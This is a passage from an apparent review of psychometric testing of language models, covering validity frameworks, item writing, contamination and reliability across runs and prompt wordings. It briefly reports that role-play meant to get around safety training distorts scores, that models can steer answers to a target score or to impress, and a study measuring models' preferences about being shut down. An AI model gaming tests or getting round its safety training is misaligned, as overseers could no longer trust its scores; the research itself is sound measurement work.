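A model may also show token bias, a preference for certain tokens whatever the question. Shuffling the options can expose a preference for the letter A, just as Jung and colleagues' reversed scale exposed the influence of position. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) lists rival explanations of a score with the controls that rule them out. For response style, the controls include shuffled or balanced options, refusal rates for each condition, and a second calculation using only the answers in which the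 model engaged with the task.

*Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) warns that tests built from unchecked generated items may be meaningless. If a language model writes the items, they may resemble its training data and so be unusually easy for it. Using a template to generate items avoids some of this risk, but a hundred variations on one drug interaction still cover only a small part of medical caution.

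### More evidence for larger claims

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Lin (2027) proposes that the amount of evidence required should depend on the claim. Lin's dual-validity framework combines psychometrics, which concerns what a score means, with causal inference, which concerns whether a study supports a conclusion about cause and effect.

Suppose the hospital's supplier adds a safety instruction to the system prompt, and the model's caution score rises by half a point. Psychometric evidence would show whether the score reflects caution. The conclusion that the instruction caused the rise faces four further threats. The rise might come from the prompt being longer or from a silent update to the model (internal validity). It might not occur in other models (external validity). The instruction might produce more talk about safety without more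 careful advice (construct validity of the cause and effect). The supplier might also have counted repeated runs as independent respondents (statistical conclusion validity).

Models can also infer more from an experimental change than the researcher intended. In one case Lin describes, researchers raised the stated price of a product from 5 to 8 dollars. The model inferred that competitors' prices and other market conditions had also changed, and its estimated probability of a purchase at first rose with the price.

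The framework distinguishes four uses of a model, and each needs more evidence than the one above it in this table.

| Use of the model | Example of a claim | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Research tool | The model sorts patients' comments as well as human coders do | Accuracy on the task and stability across prompt variants |
| Evaluation target | The model tends to answer medical questions cautiously | Reliability and evidence that the score reflects the construct |
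| Human simulator | The model's answers match those of British nurses | A match with data from British nurses, including the spread of answers and the correlations between them |
| Cognitive model | The model weighs risks by a process like a person's | Interventions inside the model showing that this process produces the answers |

Reliability has to be established first because it limits every later result. The correlation between a test and an outcome can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate with an outcome at no more than about 0.63. Lin notes that a common target for established human tests is a reliability of 0.70 to 0.90, but does not set a pass mark for models.

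Even a reliable score must measure something the model has. Human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has shown that a language model has either. Lin proposes "computational analogs", which keep a construct's role in a theory but drop the human mechanism. For anxiety, the analog might be a pattern of hesitation, negative language and expressions of uncertainty.

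### The workflow

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, turns the framework into six stages.

1. Define the goal. Researchers decide which of the four uses they have in mind and where their conclusions will stop applying.
2. Build and validate the instrument. They redefine the construct for a model, write several items for each part of it and have experts review them. They then test reliability before they examine structure, relations to other measures and consequences.
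3. Design the experiment. They vary the suspected cause while controlling the format, the position of information and the rest of the prompt, and they register the plan in advance.
4. Run and document it. They keep the exact prompts and raw outputs, with the model version, settings and dates.
5. Analyse the results. They allow for the dependence between answers from one model, and check whether the finding survives other prompts and settings.
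6. Report and reconsider. They limit their claims to what they tested, and rename or redefine a construct that failed validation.

Lin gives sample sizes for some stages, which concern the precision of results rather than their validity. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, or enough to estimate the average score to within 0.2 points on a five-point scale with 95 per cent confidence. If scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.6, that precision takes about 35 runs. Statistical models that nest answers within language models need roughly 20 language models, and Lin would treat a comparison of fewer than five as purely descriptive.

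Under the workflow, researchers should also default to names that describe the behaviour they measured, such as "response-organization tendency". They may call it "conscientiousness-analogous" if they argue that it is partly continuous with the human trait. To call it simply "conscientiousness", they need evidence that the test measures the same thing in models and people.

Lin's worked example renames "LLM selfhood" as "self-referential response consistency". In one item, a user asks about quantum entanglement, which could mean the physics, a metaphor or a film. The model chooses whether to answer directly, note the ambiguity, ask what the user means or briefly cover every possibility. A model's consistency on such items can be measured, but it has little obvious connection with selfhood. The new name is more accurate, although it doesn't show that the construct is useful. Lin reports no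 data for the example, so it is unknown whether the battery would pass its own checks.

### The case for AI-specific tests

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers mistake what kind of thing they are measuring when they treat a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which has no pulse even though the monitor may show a number.

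Sühr and colleagues also explain why a human-looking score is weak evidence. On one Big Five questionnaire, average human scores range from 2.89 for negative emotionality to 3.66 for agreeableness. A model that answered at random on the five-point scale would average 3, so it could look roughly human on several traits. They recommend instead making predictions that are likely to fail if the theory is wrong.

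For comparisons between people and models, they require measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. They write the answer to item i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the level of the trait, αᵢ is the item's baseline, λᵢ is how strongly the answer follows the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Suppose the baseline is 3 and both a person and a model have a trait level of 1. If λ is 0.8 for people and 0.1 for models, their expected answers are 3.8 and 3.1. The gap of 0.7 comes entirely from the item.

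Sühr and colleagues want researchers to find the dimensions on which models differ and to define new constructs for them. They don't yet offer a procedure, and they leave open what counts as a respondent, how a test can stay valid as models change, and which models would make up a representative sample. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were derived from a few pre-trained ones. Sühr and colleagues' position is milder than their paper's title suggests, because they also accept recalibrating existing tests for models.

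### Six characteristics of personality

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) collected six characteristics that psychologists commonly attribute to personality traits. Traits are internal to the person, stable over time and consistent across situations. They also distinguish individuals, influence behaviour and summarise it well. Zierahn and colleagues reviewed research on models' answers to Big Five tests and concluded that the answers do not fully meet any of the six.

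There is strong evidence that models' scores are not consistent across situations, since they shift with the prompt, an assigned personality and the conversational partner. Human traits also summarise models poorly, because items such as "I leave my belongings around" don't apply to them and models often refuse to answer. Zierahn and colleagues find that most studies report the same socially desirable profile across models, high in agreeableness and conscientiousness and low in neuroticism, although some report distinct profiles.

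For the other characteristics, the evidence is mixed or missing. In some studies, models gave coherent answers that could reflect something internal, but in others their answers varied with the format. Repeated tests gave similar scores in some studies and unstable scores in another. Assigning models a personality by prompt changed their behaviour in several experiments, but models' self-descriptions did not consistently predict how they acted. So "not fully met" covers both characteristics the evidence counts against and characteristics researchers have barely tested.

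Zierahn and colleagues allow that models may have traits of another kind, such as how strictly they follow instructions and how readily they adapt. They would require tests of stability, consistency and measurement invariance before anyone called these "traits".

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Main demand | Numerical threshold | Behaviour | Norms | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
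| Löhn and colleagues | Seven requirements | None | Possible evidence of validity | None; they advise against comparing models with people | The complete test set-up |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | New items, several task versions, good controls | None | The main evidence | None | Scores tied to the prompt |
| Lin | Evidence that grows with the claim | Guides to precision and sample size, but no pass mark for validity | Scores should predict relevant outcomes | Invariance before comparing averages with people's | A checklist for each stage |
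| Sühr and colleagues | Constructs and tests made for AI | None | Scores should predict it | The reference population is an open question | A call for common standards |
| Zierahn and colleagues | Proof that a proposed trait meets six criteria | None | One of the six criteria | None | No list |

### Repair, replace or stop speaking of traits

The best argument for repairing human tests is that some failures disappear when researchers change the method. Lin cites a test that added detailed scenarios to abstract statements. The results showed sensible relations between traits, such as a strong negative one between agreeableness and the "dark" traits. Another team adapted a test of implicit associations to measure the sentiment that models attach to 5,000 neutral words. The test's scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. That is impressive, though both measures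 concern the emotional tone of words, so they are more closely related than a questionnaire and medical advice are. Löhn and colleagues argue that every modification needs fresh validation. Evidence that the original test measures a trait in humans does not carry over to a repaired version, even if that version still uses the trait's name.

One argument for replacing human tests is that psychologists derived the Big Five from differences between people, who have bodies and life histories. There is little reason to expect models to differ along the same lines. But measuring new traits doesn't necessarily predict behaviour better, and Contreras's AI-native scores barely correlated with the models' rated behaviour.

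Researchers can also drop traits and measure behaviour directly. A hospital that wants to know whether a model asks about allergies can test that without calling the model conscientious. Zierahn and colleagues recommend such functional evaluation for present purposes, but testing a list of behaviours provides little evidence about situations nobody tested. Hagendorff and colleagues value constructs because constructs support predictions about how a model will generalise. Ye and colleagues define a construct in behavioural terms that allow such predictions.

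For a narrow decision such as the hospital's, the case for direct measurement is stronger, because the relevant behaviour is known and easy to sample. Trait scores would be worth using if they predicted behaviour that the direct tests did not cover. An experiment could give the same models a repaired human test, an AI-native test and a sample of direct tests, then compare how well each predicts the models' behaviour in new situations.

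### Official adoption

These proposals are all research papers, and none reports that a professional or standards body has adopted it. Löhn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had not settled on standards. A year later, Sühr and colleagues knew of no widely adopted framework for developing and validating AI benchmarks as measuring instruments, though shared software for running benchmarks existed. Lin's review still lists professional standards with reliability thresholds among the field's needs.

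Researchers can already use Lin's preregistration template and reporting checklist. They can also run tests with *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a Python package whose developers found that results varied strongly with the wording and order of prompts. Shared software makes tests easier to repeat, but researchers still have to decide how much variation is acceptable.

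## Writing items and checking that they cover the trait

Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the whole trait its developers want to measure. For example, a test of caution in medical chatbots can be flawed before any model takes it because its items are about the wrong things. According to *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025), content validity depends on expert judgement, whereas other kinds of validity often depend on statistics.

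### From a definition to a pool of items

The developer starts by defining the trait narrowly enough to exclude some behaviors. The hospital's supplier could define medical caution as the tendency to look for missing information and point out danger before giving advice that might hurt someone. Under this definition, neither a vague answer nor a disclaimer at the end of every reply counts as caution.

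The next step is to list the behaviours that show the trait. A cautious model, for example, asks which other medicines a patient takes, sends someone with chest pain to emergency care and says that it can't diagnose a rash from a description. Each behaviour needs several items, some forward-keyed and some reverse-keyed. "Before I suggest a dose, I tend to ask what else the person takes" is forward-keyed, and "When someone asks for a dose, I tend to give one straight away" is reverse-keyed. The second item describes a behaviour of its own, which makes it easier to answer than a sentence with "not" in it.

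The items Contreras wrote for the AI-native instrument describe observable tendencies ("I tend to", not "I feel"), avoid absolutes and self-deprecating language, and never ask a model to compare itself with other models. Lin warns about prompts that dictate the answer. For example, "Describe how a highly conscientious person would organize their week" mostly measures whether a model follows instructions.

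### Expert ratings and a trial run

Experts then rate how relevant each item is to the definition. The item-level content validity index (I-CVI) is the share who consider it relevant:

I-CVI = number of experts who rate the item relevant / number of experts who rate it

Suppose five experts rate three items.

| Item | Experts who rate it relevant | I-CVI |
|---|---|---|
| Before I suggest a dose, I tend to ask what else the person takes | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
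| When someone describes chest pain, I tend to explain the possible causes first (reverse-keyed) | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| I tend to end my answers with a disclaimer | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

The average is 0.73 with all three items and 0.90 without the disclaimer item. A small panel makes the index crude. If all five experts decided by coin toss, four or more would approve a given item about 19 per cent of the time.

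*Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)* (2026) used the index on a scale for people. Four human experts and ChatGPT rated 43 items for clarity and relevance. The developers dropped 13 items with an index below 0.70 and split others that combined several ideas, which left 39. If ChatGPT's vote counted like the rest, it could remove an item that three of the four people had accepted, because 3/4 is above the cut-off and 3/5 is below it. If a test for chatbots were built this way, a language model would help choose the questions for other language models.

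A high index doesn't guarantee coverage. Twenty items about doses could all score 1.00 in a test with nothing on urgent symptoms, so the experts should also see the list of behaviours and point out what is missing. Finding people who can do this is difficult. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which describes another scale for people, all seven experts had published on value alignment or scale development, but only three rated themselves as experts in both, and two rated themselves as experts in neither.

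The developer then tries the remaining items on a few models. An item fails if models refuse or misread it, or if they all give the same answer. Contreras kept 100 of 240 agreement items, those with a loading of at least 0.40 on one factor and below 0.30 on the others. A loading measures how strongly the answers to an item follow a factor. Dropping items on statistical grounds can undo the experts' work. If every item on urgent symptoms fails, the remaining items form a narrower test, and the developer has to go back to the list of behaviours.

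### Items that presuppose a human life

Many items written for humans assume that the respondent has a body, a childhood or a social life. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), researchers gave models the BFI-44 instructions, in which the example is whether you are someone who "likes to spend time with others". *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) adds that models can't respond appropriately to items about self-awareness and physical experience.

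Models' answers to such items may reflect something other than the intended trait. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated a sample of the items on six properties. Models that scored higher on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable items. An answer about grief or nausea may therefore partly reflect how readily a model claims to have experiences at all. This explanation is incomplete, since the six properties accounted for only 22.1 per cent of the variation in how items related to the component.

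*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), which describes a questionnaire for conversational agents, gives "keeps things neat and tidy" as an example of an item that doesn't transfer to machines. The questionnaire's developers wrote most of the items from scratch, about behaviour, and cut the set from 127 to 90 after four experts reviewed it.

A tidiness item rewritten for a chatbot should still capture orderliness, one part of conscientiousness. "My answers are well organised" would invite self-praise. "When a question has several parts, I tend to answer them one at a time" describes behaviour that anyone can check in a transcript. Its reverse-keyed partner could be "When a question has several parts, I tend to cover them together in one paragraph". The new items still don't measure quite the same thing as the original. A tidy person puts things away when nobody is watching, while a chatbot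 may separate its points only because its developer preferred that format.

### Refusals and translated items

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPsychoBench*, measured how often models fail to give a usable answer to items written for people. They gave 21 questionnaires, with 777 items in 112 subscales, to six models five times each at temperature 0. With no added prompt, an average of 70.12 per cent of answers were usable, with 87.26 per cent for Gemini 2.0 and 49.94 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one example they give, an item asks whether the respondent prefers to make new friends at a party or chat with old ones. A model may reply that it can't attend parties, or that both are equally important.

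Xie and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone taking a psychological test, according to their "authentic emotions and thoughts". The share of usable answers rose to 90.40 per cent. The prompt raised some scores by an average of 3.3 per cent of the maximum score and lowered others by an average of 2.1 per cent. Role-play designed to get around a model's safety training distorted scores considerably more.

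These shifts are small, but Xie and colleagues could calculate them only for items with usable answers both with and without the prompt. Items that a model answered only with the prompt have no baseline score, and the assigned role may affect those answers most. A model's refusal to answer the party question also shows that the item is bad. Rewriting the item would fix that problem, whereas the prompt makes the model answer as a person who goes to parties.

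The benchmark also covers eight languages. Xie and colleagues machine-translated the English material into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, and two researchers checked a sample. In 43 of the 112 subscales, scores deviated from the English ones by 5 to 20.2 per cent of the maximum, or about a quarter of a point to one point on a five-point scale. The largest gap was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. Extraversion was 8.2 per cent higher in Russian, and optimism was 6.4 per cent lower in Japanese.

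Xie and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences between the cultures that produced the training texts. That is plausible, especially for the Arabic result, but a spot check can't rule out translation errors. If the hospital has Arabic-speaking patients, clinicians who speak Arabic should rate the Arabic items separately.

### Agreement items, forced choice and scenarios

The same behaviour can go into a test in three formats.

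| Format | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "Before I suggest a dose, I tend to ask what else the person takes." (1 to 5) | A model can agree with everything that sounds good |
| Forced choice | Which describes you better: "I ask what else the person takes" or "I explain things in plain words"? | Statements need careful matching, and scoring needs a statistical model |
| Scenario | A user asks how much of a painkiller to take. Do you (A) give the usual dose, (B) ask about other medicines, (C) suggest a pharmacist or (D) explain how the drug works? | Each item takes longer to write, covers one situation and needs a defensible scoring key |

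Agreement items are the easiest to write and score, but they are also easy to fake. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models 60 Big Five statements written for humans, first one at a time and then in 30 pairs, which makes the paired version an adapted instrument. The two statements in each pair differed by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale of desirability, as rated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played 50 personas with known trait levels, answering once honestly and once to make the best possible impression.

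With agreement items, the instruction to impress significantly shifted scores towards the desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and trait, but with forced choice, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. Forced-choice scores also followed the personas' true trait levels less closely, although most correlations stayed at 0.50 or above. Part of this loss may come from having half as many answers, since each pair yields only one. The experiment tested models in assigned roles, so it is still unclear how much forced choice would change a model's default description of itself.

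If the pairs are scored by counting choices, each choice gives a point to one trait or another, so all respondents get the same total. A model that is high on every trait then looks just like one that is low on every trait. Okada and colleagues avoided this with item response theory, which estimates trait levels from the pattern of answers and so allows comparisons between respondents.

Lin prefers scenarios to abstract self-description because scenarios are about observable outputs. But a model that picks an answer option is still only claiming what it would do. If it instead writes a reply, for example to a patient in the scenario, the test comes closer to measuring behaviour, but someone then has to rate the replies. Language models can write scenarios quickly, though *Measure what Matters* (2025) notes that validation of tests generated with ChatGPT remains limited.

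Results from one item format may not hold in another. Contreras compared agreement items and scenario items intended to measure the same traits, and the two formats' rankings of the 25 models were unrelated (average correlation −0.067). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derived its scenarios directly from self-report statements, but models' agreement with the statements still predicted their choices in the scenarios poorly.

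### What models know about the tests

Contamination can involve an item's wording, the trait it measures or its scoring key. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, by Han, Song and colleagues, tested 21 models for all three using four inventories written for people, including the BFI-44 and the PVQ-40, a 40-item questionnaire about values.

Researchers tested recall by giving each model the name of an inventory and an item number and asking for the exact wording. They scored similarity of meaning, so a paraphrase earned credit. The replies had an average similarity of 0.31 to the items, about the same as the 0.32 for a general definition of the trait. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 0.67 on the BFI-44, where the definitions scored 0.32. It also filled in a missing keyword in 84 per cent of BFI-44 items, compared with an average of 34 per cent across the models.

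Models did far better at matching items to traits, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.94. Guessing on the BFI-44 would give about 0.2. In the last test, Han and colleagues gave the models a target score and asked for the answer that would produce it. The models' average error on the BFI-44 was 0.37 points, compared with 1.73 for random answers, and GPT-5 made no errors. The average error on the PVQ-40 was 0.35 points.

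The evidence that models memorised the items' wording is strong for GPT-5 and weak for the average model. In the other two tests, newly written control items would help separate memory from ordinary understanding, because a model that did equally well on them couldn't be relying on remembered wording. The target test also shows only that models can steer their scores when asked, not that they do so unprompted.

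A model that can identify how items are scored can make a test look excellent. Suppose training has led three models to present themselves as agreeable to different degrees, corresponding to scores of 5, 4 and 3 on a five-point scale. They answer 5, 4 and 3 on forward-keyed items and 1, 2 and 3 on reverse-keyed items. After scoring, every item ranks the models identically, every pair of items correlates at exactly 1, and a second run gives the same result. Reverse-keyed items can expose a model that agrees with everything, but not one that recognises which items are reverse-keyed. The scores are perfectly reliable but may be unrelated to how the models treat an angry user.

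### Remedies for contamination

A model can't have memorised the wording of unpublished items, but it can still recognise the trait they measure. Scores on Contreras's new items still barely tracked behaviour, so memorised items can't be the only reason for gaps between scores and behaviour.

Paraphrasing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Bhandari and colleagues had GPT-4o restructure each question and required a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. That threshold checks that the meaning is preserved, but it doesn't test whether a model still recognises the item, and a closer paraphrase is probably easier to recognise. Lin suggests comparing scores on differently worded versions, because a systematic difference points to retrieval from the training data. But sensitivity to wording could produce the same difference, and equal scores wouldn't rule out contamination,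 because a model might recognise the trait in both versions.

A model can still learn the pattern behind a template used to generate items, and each new batch needs its own content check because the experts rated earlier items. Switching to pictures doesn't help if the pictures are famous, because a model may already know them. *GenPT* (2026) questioned image-capable models about classical projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous pictures, and found strong signs that the models already knew the material.

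Keeping the item pool secret is the most direct way to keep items out of training data, but little published evidence shows how well this works for language models. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the items. Testing a hosted model sends the items to the company that runs it, so the pool stays secret only if the company doesn't keep them for training. A tester could hold back part of the pool and use it only on later versions of the model. If scores on the used items diverged from scores on the held-back ones, the used items would probably have leaked.

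## Measuring reliability across runs, seeds and prompt wordings

A test with well-chosen items can still produce inconsistent scores. When that happens with people, psychologists usually blame the test, because they assume that a person's traits are fairly steady. Ye and colleagues point out that with a language model, the test may be badly designed or the model's answers may depend on the context. A researcher who calls a score reliable therefore has to say what changed between the measurements.

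### Five kinds of reliability

| What changes | What stays the same | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Run or seed | Prompt and model version | Intraclass correlation |
| Wording, format or option order | Meaning of the question, model version | Generalisability coefficient, or the correlation between two forms of the test |
| Items within a scale | Prompt and model version | Cronbach's alpha |
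| Earlier conversation | Items and model version | Correlation between scores after different conversations, and the average shift |
| Model version | The whole test | Test-retest correlation, and the average shift |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the quantity written earlier as ρ, the share of the variance that comes from differences between respondents:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

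Here σ²_within is the variance between runs of the same respondent. An ordinary correlation does not reflect a shift that affects every model equally. If an update raised every model's caution score by one point, the old and new scores would still correlate at 1. The table therefore includes the average shift, which is also the only evidence available when a researcher tests a single model.

### Repeating the same prompt

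Recent models tend to give similar answers when exactly the same prompt is repeated. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered as a range of personas, three times each. The ICC averaged 0.825 across 15 outcomes, so about 17.5 per cent of the variance came from chance differences between runs. Averaging n runs raises reliability from r to nr / [1 + (n − 1)r], so three runs would raise 0.825 to 0.93.

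Averaging over items also improves reliability. When Plisiecki and colleagues gave human questionnaires to 50 models, three items came up twice with identical prompts. The models gave the same answer both times in only 70.5 per cent of cases, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.55. But the models' averages over 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires correlated at 0.915.

Trait scores on Contreras's AI-native instrument correlated at 0.965 or more across runs. For seven of the 25 models, the probability of each answer was also available, and averages calculated from those probabilities correlated at 0.999 with the averages over 30 runs. For short numerical answers, a tester who can see the probabilities may not need many runs.

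A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, which hides a model's uncertainty and can make it look more reliable than it is. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites research in which accuracy varied even at this setting, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points. If a model does answer identically every time, its reliability across runs is 1 by definition. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that an LLM judge can have a reliability of 1 even when rewording its scoring instruction would change its ratings.

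### What Cronbach's alpha leaves out

Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items of a scale go together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ²_total)

where k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of respondents' answers to item i, and σ²_total is the variance of their total scores. If the items are unrelated, the total varies only as much as the items do separately, and alpha is 0. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1. Length matters as well. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of about 0.81, and forty such items have an alpha of about 0.94.

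Suppose models A, B and C score 4, 3 and 2 on every item when the options have letters. When the options have numbers, they score 2, 3 and 4. Alpha is exactly 1 both times, although the ranking has reversed. Every item in an administration comes with the same instruction and the same option labels. If those push all of a model's answers in one direction, the items appear to agree. (A habit of agreeing with everything can distort alpha too.)

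Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, raised this objection to an earlier study that used alpha and similar coefficients to validate personality tests on Google's PaLM model. Ye and colleagues report that models often reach an alpha above 0.8 on multiple-choice personality tests even though their answers agree poorly across different forms of the same test.

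### Counting wording as error

Generalisability theory splits the variance in scores into components, one for each thing that varied in the study. Suppose researchers give many models a caution test in several wordings, with several runs of each, and estimate these components:

- 0.10 between models
- 0.15 between wordings within a model
- 0.20 left over, mostly chance differences between runs

With w wordings and n runs of each, the reliability of a model's average score is

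reliability = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_wording/w + σ²_residual/(wn))

A researcher who uses one wording and 30 runs can't separate the model's caution (variance 0.10) from its reaction to that wording (0.15). Both look like differences between models, so the apparent reliability is (0.10 + 0.15) / (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20/30) = 0.97. But someone who wants the score to hold for other wordings has to count the 0.15 as error, which lowers the reliability to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20/30) = 0.39. Spreading the same 30 conversations over ten wordings raises it to 0.82.

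| Wordings | Runs of each | Conversations per item | Reliability across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.90 |

With only one wording, adding runs cannot raise reliability above 0.40. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore add wordings before adding runs.

The 0.15 should include only shifts that differ between models, because a wording that raises every score equally does not change the ranking. Anyone comparing a score with a fixed cut-off also has to include shifts that are the same for every model.

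### How much wording and option order matter

Gupta and colleagues gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models a 300-item human Big Five questionnaire, using three prompts that other research groups had used. One prompt listed the options with letters, another listed them with numbers, and the third asked for a number from 1 to 5 without listing options. ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57, 3.22 or 2.47, depending on the prompt. Reversing the options or the scale changed the score by 0.50 to 1.13 points. Of 30 significance tests per model, 29 showed a difference for ChatGPT and 19 to 26 for the Llama models.

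With the third prompt, all five of ChatGPT's trait scores fell between 2.47 and 2.68. It seems unlikely that one model has almost the same level of five different traits, so the format probably influenced the answers more than the statements did. The three prompts also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave two human questionnaires to 13 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, each playing five personas. They used five equivalent versions each of the persona description, task instruction, item and option symbols, and combined them into 625 prompts for every item and persona. On the Big Five Inventory, switching between equivalent prompts moved the answers by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps on the five-point scale, depending on the model. Changing the task instruction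 or the option symbols usually had a larger effect than paraphrasing the item.

Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the explained variation in each item came from these irrelevant changes and how much from the choice of persona. Even in the 14-billion-parameter models, the irrelevant changes accounted for more than half of that variation for some items. The result may not hold for much larger models. It is also based on token probabilities, and Schwager and colleagues cite a counterargument that such measures exaggerate sensitivity to prompts.

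Researchers disagree about which changes to the prompt reduce reliability most. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), rewording the questions in human questionnaires made scores vary more than adding a line of role-play framing to the prompt did. But one added line is a small change, so the answer may depend on which variants researchers compare.

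Some newer models are more stable. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* reports high reliability across five runs for nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on seven questionnaires written for people. Given the answers from a single run, a classifier identified which of the nine models produced them about 81 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing. Scores from a second, equivalent prompt differed only slightly for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini but more for other models. The researchers used the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in June, so silent model updates may explain part of the difference. Using both prompts in both months would have separated the effect of wording from the effect of updates.

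A change of format can affect results even more than a change of wording. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. The study used five question formats, including a choice between two outcomes and a direct request for an exchange rate. Only five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. In that analysis, 87.6 per cent of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's changed with the format.

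With five formats and five runs, the reliability of a model's ordering of the outcomes was 0.35. Hung projects that ten runs would raise it to 0.38 and ten formats to 0.52. The five formats use rather different questions, so these figures don't measure sensitivity to paraphrase, but they do show the worked example's pattern in real data from 2026 models.

### Model size, reasoning and earlier conversation

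Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, collected more than two million answers from models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a test of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. They also adapted both tests, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The experiments varied five things:

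- the order of the questions, in 250 random arrangements
- the wording, with 100 paraphrases of each item
- the persona, from a helpful assistant to a Buddhist monk or someone with an antisocial personality
- whether the model reasoned before it answered
- whether earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation

Most of the experiments ran at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain the variation.

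Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on individual questions. A model that answers 4 in nine question orders and 5 in a tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging nine items into a trait score would reduce this to about 0.1 if the items varied independently, but they may not, because the question order affects the whole run. Reliability also depends on how much models differ from each other, since an error of 0.1 matters much more when their scores are 0.1 apart than when they are a full point apart.

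Reasoning generally made the answers more variable, even though most models assigned higher probabilities to the tokens they chose. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces different justifications in different runs, which lead to different answers. The comparison used a temperature of 0.6, so a long chain of reasoning also included more randomly sampled tokens that could change the answer.

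Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters more variable and the four larger ones less variable. Paraphrasing significantly increased variability only in the four larger models. The adapted items were about as unstable as the originals, so references to human life can't be the main cause of the instability.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. That goes well beyond their evidence, because they measured questionnaire answers and found that variability fell as model size increased. They caution that this trend may be affected by larger models' more extreme average scores, which leave less room to vary.

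Question order matters only if the earlier questions stay in the conversation, so a tester can remove its effect by asking each item in a new conversation. But patients will ask the hospital's chatbot questions in the middle of a conversation, and answers can drift as a conversation goes on. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models playing patients completed an eating disorder questionnaire written for humans. Across 50 separate conversations, scores for five of six models varied by only 2 to 4 per cent of their average. But during a neutral conversation of nine exchanges, scores rose in four of five models.

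Self-reports can also stay stable while behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' self-ratings moved by no more than 0.2 points on average between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation, while observers' ratings of the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points. In an earlier study, *Stick to your Role!* (2024), simulated characters talked about different topics before answering a human values questionnaire. For every model tested, the ranking of the characters was less stable than rankings of people are.

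Reliability across model updates has received less attention. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) tested several models at different times and reports limited stability in its title. Developers have since replaced those models, so the finding mainly shows that researchers should report the test date with every score.

### Error or a property of the model

Schwager and colleagues treat a shift between equivalent prompts as method variance, variation that the measuring method adds. Hagendorff and colleagues would instead attach a score to the system prompt that produced it. Which view to use depends on the claim. The hospital will use one system prompt, so its supplier needs to know that prompt's effect. The supplier can't control how patients phrase their questions, so score differences between phrasings make any single score less trustworthy.

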